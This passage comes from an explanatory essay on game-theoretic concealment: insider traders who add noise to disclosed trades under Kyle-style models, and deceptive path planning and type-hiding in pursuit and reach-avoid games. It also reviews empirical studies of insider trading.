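The size of the order drops out only if 2αγ = 1 and αγ² = λ, which together give γ = 2λ. A disclosed share must therefore move the price twice as far as a share the market maker sees only as part of the total order.

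This fixes how much her orders vary. Let V be the variance of her order and C its covariance with the gap. By Bayes' rule for normal variables, λ = C/(V + σu²) and γ = C/V. Since γ is twice λ, V must equal σu². In every round, her trade varies exactly as much as the noise traders' trade, however she divides it between information and noise. (In the last round she adds no noise, but the one-round model gives the same variance.)

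### Dividing the secret over the rounds

Let k(n)² be the variance that the disclosure in round n removes from the market's belief. It measures how much of the secret she uses up in that round. The market maker breaks even on average, so she earns what the noise traders lose, which is λ(n)σu², or k(n)σu/2. Her problem is to choose the numbers k(n) to

maximise k(1) + k(2) + … + k(N), subject to k(1)² + k(2)² + … + k(N)² ≤ σF²

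The limit plays the same role as the bound on the total movement of a belief in a repeated game. Profit grows with the square root of the information used, so the first bit she uses in any round earns more than the next. She therefore does best to use an equal amount, σF²/N, in each round. Yan and colleagues prove that this one-person problem determines the whole equilibrium. Once we know the k(n), the added noise in each round is

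variance of z(n) = σu² × (variance left after the round) / (variance left before it)

With four rounds, an initial variance of 100 and σu = 1,000, the equilibrium is:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before the round | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Variance revealed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Shares traded per dollar of gap | 50 | 67 | 100 | 200 |
| Variance of the trade due to information, as a share of σu² | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
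| Variance of the added noise, as a share of σu² | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance that she trades the wrong way | 33% | 30% | 25% | 0% |

In each round, the information and the noise together account for all of σu². The share due to information rises because she reveals the same 25 units each round while the amount left to reveal shrinks. In the last round she has no future profits to protect, so she trades on her remaining information without adding noise, and her report reveals the value.

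She earns $2,500 per round on average, or $10,000 in all. If she revealed everything in the first round, she would earn $5,000 and then nothing. With N rounds, she earns √N times as much as she would by revealing everything at once.

The last row of the table counts the trades in which she buys an overvalued share or sells an undervalued one. Huddart and colleagues call this kind of concealment *dissimulation*. It looks expensive, but it costs her nothing on average. With these numbers, λ is a quarter of a cent, γ is half a cent and α is 100. If the share is worth $12 more than expected, her first order could have any of these results:

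| First order | Average profit in round 1 | Gap after disclosure | Average later profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 400 | −$5,200 | $14 | $19,600 | $14,400 |
| None | $0 | $12 | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Buy 600 | $6,300 | $9 | $8,100 | $14,400 |
| Buy 1,200 | $10,800 | $6 | $3,600 | $14,400 |
| Buy 2,400 | $14,400 | $0 | $0 | $14,400 |

Selling 400 shares loses the trader money at first but makes the market believe that the share is worth $2 less, and she earns the loss back by trading against that mistake. As in poker, the exact mixture matters, because the market maker would adjust its prices to any other mixture.

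### Pretending to learn the value in instalments

Kyle's conference discussion of the new model, *Discussion of "Kyle Meets Friedman"* (2025), gives a shorter derivation of the same answer. It supposes that the insider splits her secret into independent parts and pretends to learn one part before each round. She then trades on that part exactly, as in the one-round model, and her report reveals only that part.

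To make the first of four parts, she draws a private error with variance 300, adds it to F and divides the sum by 4. The result is the best estimate of F for somebody who sees only the noisy sum, and its variance is (100 + 300)/16 = 25. If F is 12 and the error is −4, the first part is 2. In a one-round game with a variance of 25, she would trade 200 shares per dollar, so she buys 400 shares. As in the table, her order is 50 shares per dollar of F plus 50 shares per dollar of the error, and the error term has three quarters of the noise traders' variance.

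Adding noise to disclosed trades applies the splitting lemma to a continuous secret. As Kyle points out, the insider doesn't need to commit in advance to adding noise. Yan and colleagues likewise show that she would gain nothing by announcing and committing to a trading rule before learning the asset's value.

### What disclosure costs

Huddart and colleagues found that disclosure brings information into prices faster and lowers the insider's profit compared with Kyle's original model. In a two-round comparison based on Yan and colleagues' figures and our numbers, the insider earns about $8,780 if she doesn't have to disclose her trades and about $7,070 if she does. After the second round, 35% of the initial variance remains without disclosure and none remains with it.

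In these examples, new noise traders arrive in each round, so more rounds also mean more noise trading to hide the insider's trades. Kim and Choi instead divide a fixed amount of noise trading among the rounds. An insider who must publish her trades then earns ½σFσu, the profit from a single round, however many rounds there are. Without disclosure, her profit approaches σFσu as trading becomes continuous, so in that limit disclosure halves her profit.

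The cost also depends on how often she must report. Kyle considers an insider who trades continuously during the day and publishes her trades only in the evening. She decides how much of the secret to use that day, and by the evening her trading has brought that part into the price. The market then learns nothing new from the report, and she earns as much as she would without disclosure. Real insiders can also place several orders before a report is due, so the model with one order per report probably overstates what the rule costs them.

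In Gong and Liu's model, several insiders know the same value. Each still randomises in every round except the last, but competition lowers their combined profit and makes the price reflect the value sooner than it would with one insider. As the rounds become very frequent, they reveal almost the whole secret immediately, whereas a single insider would reveal it at a steady rate.

### When she stops randomising

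Insiders often learn things over time. In Yan and colleagues' full model, F is a sum of independent parts, and the insider learns one of them before each round. Her trading rule is the same, except that she uses the sum of the parts she knows so far. She can save information for later but can't use it before she has it, so for every round n,

k(1)² + … + k(n)² ≤ variance of the parts learned up to round n

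Yan and colleagues compare the informed trader to a person who can save but not borrow, and who wants to spend about the same amount each year. Kyle prefers to compare her to the owner of an oil field, who can leave oil in the ground but can't sell oil that nobody has found. She saves information by adding noise, and trades without noise in rounds when she doesn't want to keep any for later.

An insider who trades in two rounds randomises her first trade only if the information she already has is greater in variance than the information still to come. If 70 units of variance arrive first and 30 later, she uses 50 in each round and adds noise to her first trade with 29% of the noise traders' variance. If 30 arrive first and 70 later, she uses all her information as it arrives and adds no noise. She then earns about $6,920, compared with $7,070 if she could split the information evenly.

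Her first report then reveals everything she knew, which seemed impossible earlier. This happens because the market maker expects her to have new information in the second round, so it keeps raising the price when she buys. A misleading first order would therefore earn her too little later to be worth its cost.

With more rounds, she considers the current round and each later one as a possible end date. For each, she calculates how much she could use per round if she spread her present stock and the information due to arrive by then evenly. She uses the smallest of these averages and randomises if her stock exceeds it. Suppose 40, 20, 10 and 30 units of information arrive over four rounds. In the first round, the averages up to rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 40, 30, 23.3 and 25, so she uses 23.3. She uses the same amount in the next two rounds, which empties her stock, and then 30 in the last.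 She adds noise only in the first two rounds.

Other changes in the outlook also affect how much she saves:

- If she is unsure how much she will learn later, she saves more. Suppose she learns 50 units in the first of two rounds and expects either 20 or 80 in the second, with equal probability. She uses about 44 in the first round, against the 50 she would use if she were certain of learning 50 more.
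- If the value may become public by itself, she uses her information sooner. With a 10% risk after each of four rounds, and all the information at the start, she plans to use 33%, 27%, 22% and 18% of it.
- If noise trading varies and she has all her information at the start, she uses it in proportion to the variance of the noise trading in each round.

### When the observer sees the trade imperfectly

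Some reports reveal trades only roughly. Large American fund managers, for example, report their holdings at the end of each quarter, not each trade. Yan and colleagues model this by letting the market maker see the insider's order plus a random error. With no error, their model is the same as that of Huddart and colleagues. As the error grows without limit, it approaches Kyle's model, in which the insider never randomises. Between these extremes, she needs to add less noise to her orders as the error grows, and beyond some point she adds none.

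Disclosure can also make it valuable for the insider to commit to a trading rule. In the two-round game without disclosure, committing would lead her to use 35% of the information in the first round instead of 31%, but would raise her profit by only about 0.2%.

The observer may also be a rival trader. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, study firms that know nothing about an asset's value but detect, with some error, what informed investors have just traded. They then trade in the same direction and compete away part of the investors' profit. The investors randomise only if the rivals' signals are precise enough. The more rivals there are, the less precise the signals need to be, because a leak costs more when more firms can exploit it. With ten rivals, investors randomise even if the error in each signal is about as large as the noise trading in the whole market.

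### Do real insiders add noise?

Outsiders can't see an insider's private random draw, so researchers have to look for its effects in public trading records. Most of the patterns in those records have explanations other than deliberate noise.

Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee (2000) studied insider trades in all companies on the three main American stock markets from 1975 to 1995. Prices moved very little when insiders traded or when they reported their trades. In the model, the report should move the price about as much as the trade does, because the market learns something from each. Yet insiders' purchases predicted later returns, mainly in small firms, which suggests that the market underreacted to them. Insiders have no reason to add noise if observers ignore their reports.

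Lakonishok and Lee also found that insiders as a group are *contrarian*, meaning they tend to buy after prices fall and sell after prices rise. Huddart and colleagues offer dissimulation as a new explanation for contrarian trading. But the noise in their model makes an insider trade against her own information, not against recent prices. Her next order depends on a gap that the market can't predict from earlier prices or reports, so she buys as often after a rise as after a fall. A simpler explanation is that insiders know when prices have moved too far. Piotroski and Roulstone (2005), in *Do insider trades reflect both contrarian beliefs and superior knowledge*, found that insiders buy more in firms whose shares look cheap or have recently done badly, and also in those whose earnings later turn out well.

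There is better evidence that insiders use their information gradually. Babajide Wintoki and two co-authors found that corporate insiders spread their trades over longer periods when their information is likely to stay valuable for longer. After adjusting for the length of these periods, the researchers found that both purchases and sales predicted sizeable abnormal returns. Insiders also tended to report their trades after the market had closed, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to protect the insiders' advantage.

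Lasfer (2023), in *Corporate insiders' exploitation of investors' anchoring bias at the 52-week high*, goes further and classifies such sequences of sales as "dissimulation sells". But spreading trades out is different from adding noise to them. In the model with disclosure, the four orders are independent, so all four have the same sign only one time in eight. A long run of sales fits Kyle's model without disclosure better, because an insider's successive orders there tend to have the same sign.

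People who trade illegally don't disclose their trades, so they can hide them among other people's noise trades. *Strategic illegal insider trading prior to price sensitive announcements* examines cases that the SEC prosecuted. These insiders were more likely to trade on days of high volume, and their trading only slightly increased the number of days with abnormally high volume. This fits the prediction that an insider uses more of her information when there is more noise trading. The sample contains only people who were caught, so it may miss the most careful insiders.

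Kim and Choi tested the theory's prediction about prices, using the shorter disclosure deadline of 2002. In their model, disclosure makes an order move the price less, especially if few market makers compete. They compared the gap between buying and selling prices before and after the change, in 692,453 daily observations of 4,046 American stocks. The average gap was 2.50% of the price in both periods, but it improved significantly more for stocks with fewer market makers than for the others. This supports the predicted effect on prices, but doesn't show whether insiders started to randomise.

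The clearest evidence that predictable trading is costly concerns large investors who don't have to publish each order. Yang and Zhu cite a 2018 study by Mehmet Sağlam, who found that big orders cost more to carry out when brokers split them into trades of regular size, at regular intervals or at a regular rate. They also cite a study of the Swedish stock market by Vincent van Kervel and Albert Menkveld, who found that some high-frequency traders first took the other side of an institution's large order, but began to trade in the same direction as the institution if the order went on for long enough. Such investors therefore have good reason to make their trades irregular. It is harder to tell whether they randomise as much as they should in theory, because the models represent the order as a single number, while a broker can also vary the timing and speed of the trades.

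## Hiding a destination or an ability while moving

An insider can place any order, whatever she knows about the share, but speed, terrain and the need to arrive somewhere limit what each type can do when moving through physical space. Engineers who study this problem usually call the hider the attacker and the observer the defender.

Some of these limits work in only one direction. For example, a fast attacker can imitate a slow one, but not the reverse. In *Deception in Differential Games*, Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) state that a movement reveals nothing if every type is able to make it and would make it in the same situation. So if there are two possible top speeds, both types must stay at or below the lower one, since any higher speed proves that the attacker is fast.

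In their example, two attackers approach a circular target, and a turret at the centre stops an attacker by turning to point at it. Both attackers have the same top speed, which the turret doesn't know. From some starting positions, this is how many attackers get through:

| | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Turret turns clockwise first | 0 | 2 |
| Turret turns anticlockwise first | 1 | 1 |

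To let through as few attackers as possible on average, the turret should turn clockwise if the attackers seem more likely to be slow, and anticlockwise otherwise. If fast attackers show their speed, one gets through. If they approach slowly, they lose ground, but the turret has to guess their speed and may let both through. Slow attackers benefit too, because a cautious turret turns anticlockwise and lets one of them through.

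*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that can move in any direction and two attackers whose top speeds may differ. The defender must decide which attacker to chase first, and the best choice depends on both speeds. From some starting positions, the attackers can move below top speed and do better than they would if the defender knew their speeds.

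### Heading for one of two goals

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which the secret is a destination. An attacker on a road network has to reach one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. Each time the attacker drives along a stretch of road, the defender sends resources equal to the length of that stretch to one of the goals, and can't move them later. The attacker wants to minimise the resources at its true goal, and the defender wants to maximise them. If the defender knew the true goal, it would send everything there, so the attacker would take the shortest route and face resources equal to that route's length.

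Let A be the goal that the defender thinks likelier at the start, and B the other one. In equilibrium, the defender keeps track of the closest the attacker has come to A, and follows this rule:

probability of sending resources to A = (new progress towards A) / (length of the stretch)

New progress is the amount by which a stretch of movement reduces the attacker's closest distance to A so far. In the paper's example, the attacker starts 3.5 away from A. A first move to a point 2 away makes new progress of 1.5, and a first move to a point 3 away makes new progress of 0.5. If the move has length 2, the defender sends resources to A with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The average amount A receives therefore equals the new progress, and it adds up to 3.5 by the time the attacker arrives.

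An attacker heading for A therefore faces 3.5 resources on average by any route that doesn't pass through B. A detour doesn't increase this number, because the defender sends everything to B when the attacker makes no new progress towards A. Type A is indifferent between these routes, so it is willing to randomise. Type B takes whichever route leaves the fewest resources at B.

A small map shows how the two strategies fit together. Suppose A and B are each 6 miles from the start by direct road. A middle road also runs 4 miles to a fork, which is 3 miles from each goal. Travelling those 4 miles brings either type 3 miles closer to its goal, so the defender sends resources to A with probability 3/4 on that stretch. Type B then faces 4 × 1/4 = 1 on the way to the fork and 3 after it, or 4 in total, compared with 6 on its direct road. Type A faces 6 by either route.

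The defender must also be willing to follow this rule. Rostobaya and colleagues show that if the attacker's route doesn't depend on where the resources go, the defender should always send them to the goal it currently thinks likelier. It will therefore randomise only if its belief is exactly one half. If the prior on A is 0.6 and type B always takes the middle road, type A has to take it with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so that the two types are equally common there. One time in three, type A drives straight to its goal:

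| What the defender sees | How often | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road to A | 0.2 | 1 |
| Middle road, before the fork | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Turn towards A at the fork | 0.4 | 1 |
| Turn towards B at the fork | 0.4 | 0 |

The average at the true goal is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, while a defender who knew the goal would get 6. All of the benefit goes to type B. If type A always drove directly to its goal, anyone on the middle road would be type B, and type B would gain nothing. If type A always took the middle road, the defender would send everything to A's goal until the fork, and the average would be 5.4.

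On other maps, the shortest route to A may also be the best route to B at first. Both types drive along it, so the belief stays at the prior and the defender sends everything to A. The attacker needs to randomise only after the routes separate. On some maps the best routes separate at once, and both types drive straight to their goals.

An attacker that must reach its goal can hide it only until it arrives, unlike the smuggler, who could hide for ever by sending half the boats to the wrong port. Driving through the wrong goal and continuing also reveals the true one. Rostobaya and colleagues therefore end the game when the attacker reaches either goal. If it is the wrong one, they add the remaining distance to the resources at the true goal, because the defender will send everything there from then on.

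### Concealing a coarse map

The secret may also be the way the hider plans its movements. To save computing time, a robot may use a simplified map that merges neighbouring grid cells into regions, and follow one rule in each region. An opponent that knows where the map lacks detail can put an obstacle there. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) studies an attacker that keeps such a map secret.

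In their example, the attacker crosses an area with obstacles and then heads for a target. Type S has a detailed map near the start and a coarse one near the target, and type G has the reverse. The defender watches six moves and then places one of two barriers near the target, one bad for type S and the other bad for type G. The attacker loses 0.1 for each move until it reaches the target, and gains 1 for reaching it.

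A type must choose between up, down, left and right with the same probabilities in every cell of a region. Suppose a route goes up in one cell and right in the next. An attacker can follow the route every time if the map puts the two cells in different regions. If the map puts them in the same region, an attacker that always goes up misses the turn, and one that chooses up or right with equal probability in each cell follows the route only one time in four. Type G therefore can't reliably follow type S's route through the obstacles, but type S can follow type G's simpler one.

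Guan and colleagues compute the best concealment by working backwards. They first find the best way to continue from each combination of type, barrier and position after six moves, then choose how often each type should take each six-move path. The optimisation has one unknown for each type and path, which is the type's prior probability multiplied by the probability that the type takes the path. The ratio of the two types' unknowns for a path gives the defender's posterior odds, so the program doesn't need to calculate beliefs separately. Without the rule about regions, this is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The rule requires the proportions between actions to be the same throughout a region, so the program has to multiply unknowns by each other. This makes it a *bilinear program*, which is harder to solve.

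If the two types are equally likely, type G always takes the simple path. Type S takes it with probability 0.358 and its own path with probability 0.642. After the simple path, the defender believes with probability 0.264 that it faces type S, and the attacker can expect these payoffs from the rest of the game:

| | Barrier against S | Barrier against G |
|---|---|---|
| Type S | −0.800 | 0.093 |
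| Type G | 0.095 | −0.225 |
| Average at a belief of 0.264 | −0.141 | −0.141 |

As in the poker game, the observer's payoffs determine how often one type imitates the other. If type S takes its own path, the defender knows the type and places the barrier against it, which leaves type S with a payoff of −0.670.

Over the whole game, the attacker earns −0.841 on average, compared with −0.978 if the defender knew its map. Guan and colleagues report this as a gain of 14%, or 30.5% excluding the first six moves, when the attacker's payoff is the same either way.

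If the prior on type S is 0.8, type S imitates type G only 9% of the time, which leads to the same posterior. If the prior is 0.2, both types take the simple path and the belief in type S stays at 0.2, so the defender places the barrier against type G. To raise that belief to 0.264, type G would sometimes have to leave the simple path, and it could get stuck among the obstacles because its map is coarse. Physical limits can therefore prevent a spread of beliefs that the splitting lemma would otherwise allow.

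The reported solution depends on the model's assumption that the attacker commits to its mixtures before the defender replies. In that solution, the defender chooses each barrier half the time after the simple path. Type S can then expect about −0.35 from the simple path and −0.67 from its own, so without the commitment it would always take the simple path. The payoffs in the table imply that type S is indifferent between the two paths only if the defender places the barrier against it about 85% of the time. The attacker's average payoff is the same in that case, but type G gets the whole benefit of the secret, much as type B did on the road map.

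### Choosing when to reveal

*On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) considers a hider that does not randomise. In its example, a pursuer and an evader move on a plane for a fixed time. The evader wants to end as far from the pursuer as possible, and the pursuer wants to end close to the evader. The evader's effort is 1.5 times as effective in one direction, either east–west or north–south, and the pursuer doesn't know which. The pursuer sees the evader's position and velocity but not its effort, so the two types can move identically by making different efforts.

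Each type follows a fixed rule that determines its movement from the current positions and the time. While the two rules prescribe the same movement, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pursuer's belief stays at the prior. When the movements first differ, the pursuer learns the type and the belief jumps to 0 or 1. Milzman and Maity call this moment the *revelation time*.

The general model penalises each player for the square of its effort. If the penalty for a certain speed is 1 in a type's weak direction, it is 1/1.5², or about 0.44, in its strong direction. While the two equally likely types move alike, one of them is using its weak direction, so the average penalty for that speed is about 0.72 in either direction. In return, the pursuer has to use the same strategy against both types.

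Milzman and Maity prove that any equilibrium of the kind they consider has at most two stages. Until the revelation time, all types of evader move identically, and afterwards both players act as if the type were public. For each revelation time, one can solve the later stage for every type and average the results. This average becomes the final payoff of the earlier stage, which can then be solved as an ordinary game by a known method. The evader chooses the revelation time that gives the best result.

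In the pursuit example, the game lasts 10 units of time. The pursuer's control over its movement falls from about 1.0 to 0.2, while the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8, with the change centred on time 5. In all four versions that Milzman and Maity tried, the evader did best by hiding its type at first and revealing it partway through. The more sudden the change in control, the closer the best time to reveal was to 5 and the more the evader gained by waiting. This makes sense because early in the game the evader can't do much with its better direction, but a pursuer that knew that direction could use the knowledge while its own control was strong.

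The plan maximises the evader's average payoff over both types, as if the evader chose it before learning its type. Milzman and Maity point out that once the evader knows its type, it may prefer to deviate from the plan. In the example, the evader starts 10 units north of the pursuer and only 1 unit east, so the two types may not benefit equally from waiting. If one type would break away early, the pursuer can infer that an evader who keeps waiting is the other type. Milzman and Maity leave this problem to later work, along with what the pursuer should believe after a movement that neither type was expected to make. Their method therefore finds candidates for an equilibrium but does not prove that each type would keep to the plan.

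### Matching exactly or randomising

With exact matching, the hider can only keep the observer's belief at the prior or reveal everything. Randomising also lets the hider move that belief to points in between, which is how it profits from its secret in the three-column game.

Matching the other types' movement is enough if the observer, acting on its prior alone, already makes a mistake that helps the player hiding its type. For example, when both types take the same road, the defender sends everything to A, which helps type B. But all types have to be able to make the same movement. Milzman and Maity assume that either type can produce any movement with enough effort, whereas Guan and colleagues' type G can't follow type S's route no matter how much effort it makes.

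A hider can also randomise once, then act the same way whatever its secret is. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) gives an example in which a defender hides from an attacker which of two assets is real. At the start, the defender guards asset 0 with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it is the decoy. If the attacker sees the defender guard asset 0, its belief that this asset is real becomes 0.53. From then on, the defender guards asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the belief doesn't change. If asset 0 is real, the attacker gets −19 for going there and 4 for going to asset 1. If asset 1 is real, it gets 1 for going to asset 0 and −25 for going to asset 1. At a belief of 0.53, both choices are worth about −9.6, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either.

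A defender whose real asset is 1 leaves it unguarded 16% of the time in the first round, which would look like a mistake if you ignored the attacker's beliefs. The paper calls behaviour like this "purposeful deception", and the defender adopts it only because it improves the outcome of the game.

### Planning against a fixed observer

Games of this kind are difficult to solve, so many researchers assume that the observer forms its beliefs by a fixed formula. The hider then only has to find the best behaviour against that formula. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, do this by adding a deception term to the hider's reward. Depending on the term, the hider is rewarded for behaving differently from its best undisguised plan, imitating a chosen false plan, or visiting real and decoy goals equally often. The user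 sets the term's weight, and Kim and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss of ordinary reward grows in proportion to it.

In tests of the method on a simulated computer network, an adversary tried to identify the real machines among decoys by inferring the system's goals from its behaviour. The disguised system kept at least 98% of its best possible reward, but a larger weight did not always hide the real machines better. In one test with one real machine and four decoys, the adversary's program found the real machine in all 100 runs when the weight was 0.3 or less, in none when it was 0.4, and in 42 when it was 0.9.

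A success rate of zero also reveals information. An adversary who knew about the disguise could rule out the machine the program named, raising the chance of a correct guess from one in five to one in four. The program fails because it is designed for a system that doesn't disguise its actions.

In path planning, the fixed observer usually expects the hider to take a nearly shortest route. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, describe two common ways to mislead it. With *exaggeration*, the hider heads for a decoy before turning to its true goal, and with *ambiguity*, it keeps all the goals equally plausible for as long as possible. Their own method lets the observer block roads as well as watch, but still assumes a formula for the observer's beliefs. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*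 (2026) includes only a passive adversary, which exists only as a model in the hider's planning.

Rostobaya and colleagues compared such methods with their equilibrium. On a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and a prior of 0.6 on goal A, the equilibrium defender places 11.4 units at the true goal on average. A defender that uses the fixed formula against the same attacker places 11. The average hides a large change for each type:

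| Resources at the true goal | Attacker heading for A | Attacker heading for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium defender | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Defender with the fixed formula | 8.3 | 15 | 11 |

They also generated 200 grids of 20 × 20 cells at each of several obstacle densities, up to 40%. Against the equilibrium defender, the equilibrium attacker did better than attackers that used ambiguity, which did better than those that used exaggeration. On a grid without obstacles, though, the defender that used the fixed formula did as well as the equilibrium defender. More obstacles reduced the average benefit of secrecy but made it vary more from one grid to another.

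The weakness of a one-sided plan is easier to see when the observer can learn. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 trips on grids with five possible goals. The observer, a neural network, saw roughly the first half of each trip and guessed the goal. After the trip, it received the true goal and the full path and used them to update itself. Methods built for a fixed observer worked at first but lost their effect as the network learned to recognise their routes.

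Cao and colleagues' own method penalises the hider for the observer's confidence in the true goal. It adjusts the hider's behaviour after each trip, and after every second trip it makes a further correction that anticipates what the observer will learn. Over all 400 trips, it kept the observer less confident in the true goal than the other methods did, but its paths were slightly longer. When they added pirates who chased the hider towards the goal that the observer predicted, the capture rate rose with the number of earlier trips for every method, but more slowly for the new one. The hider in these simulations also sees the observer's prediction after every trip, which a real hider could rarely do.
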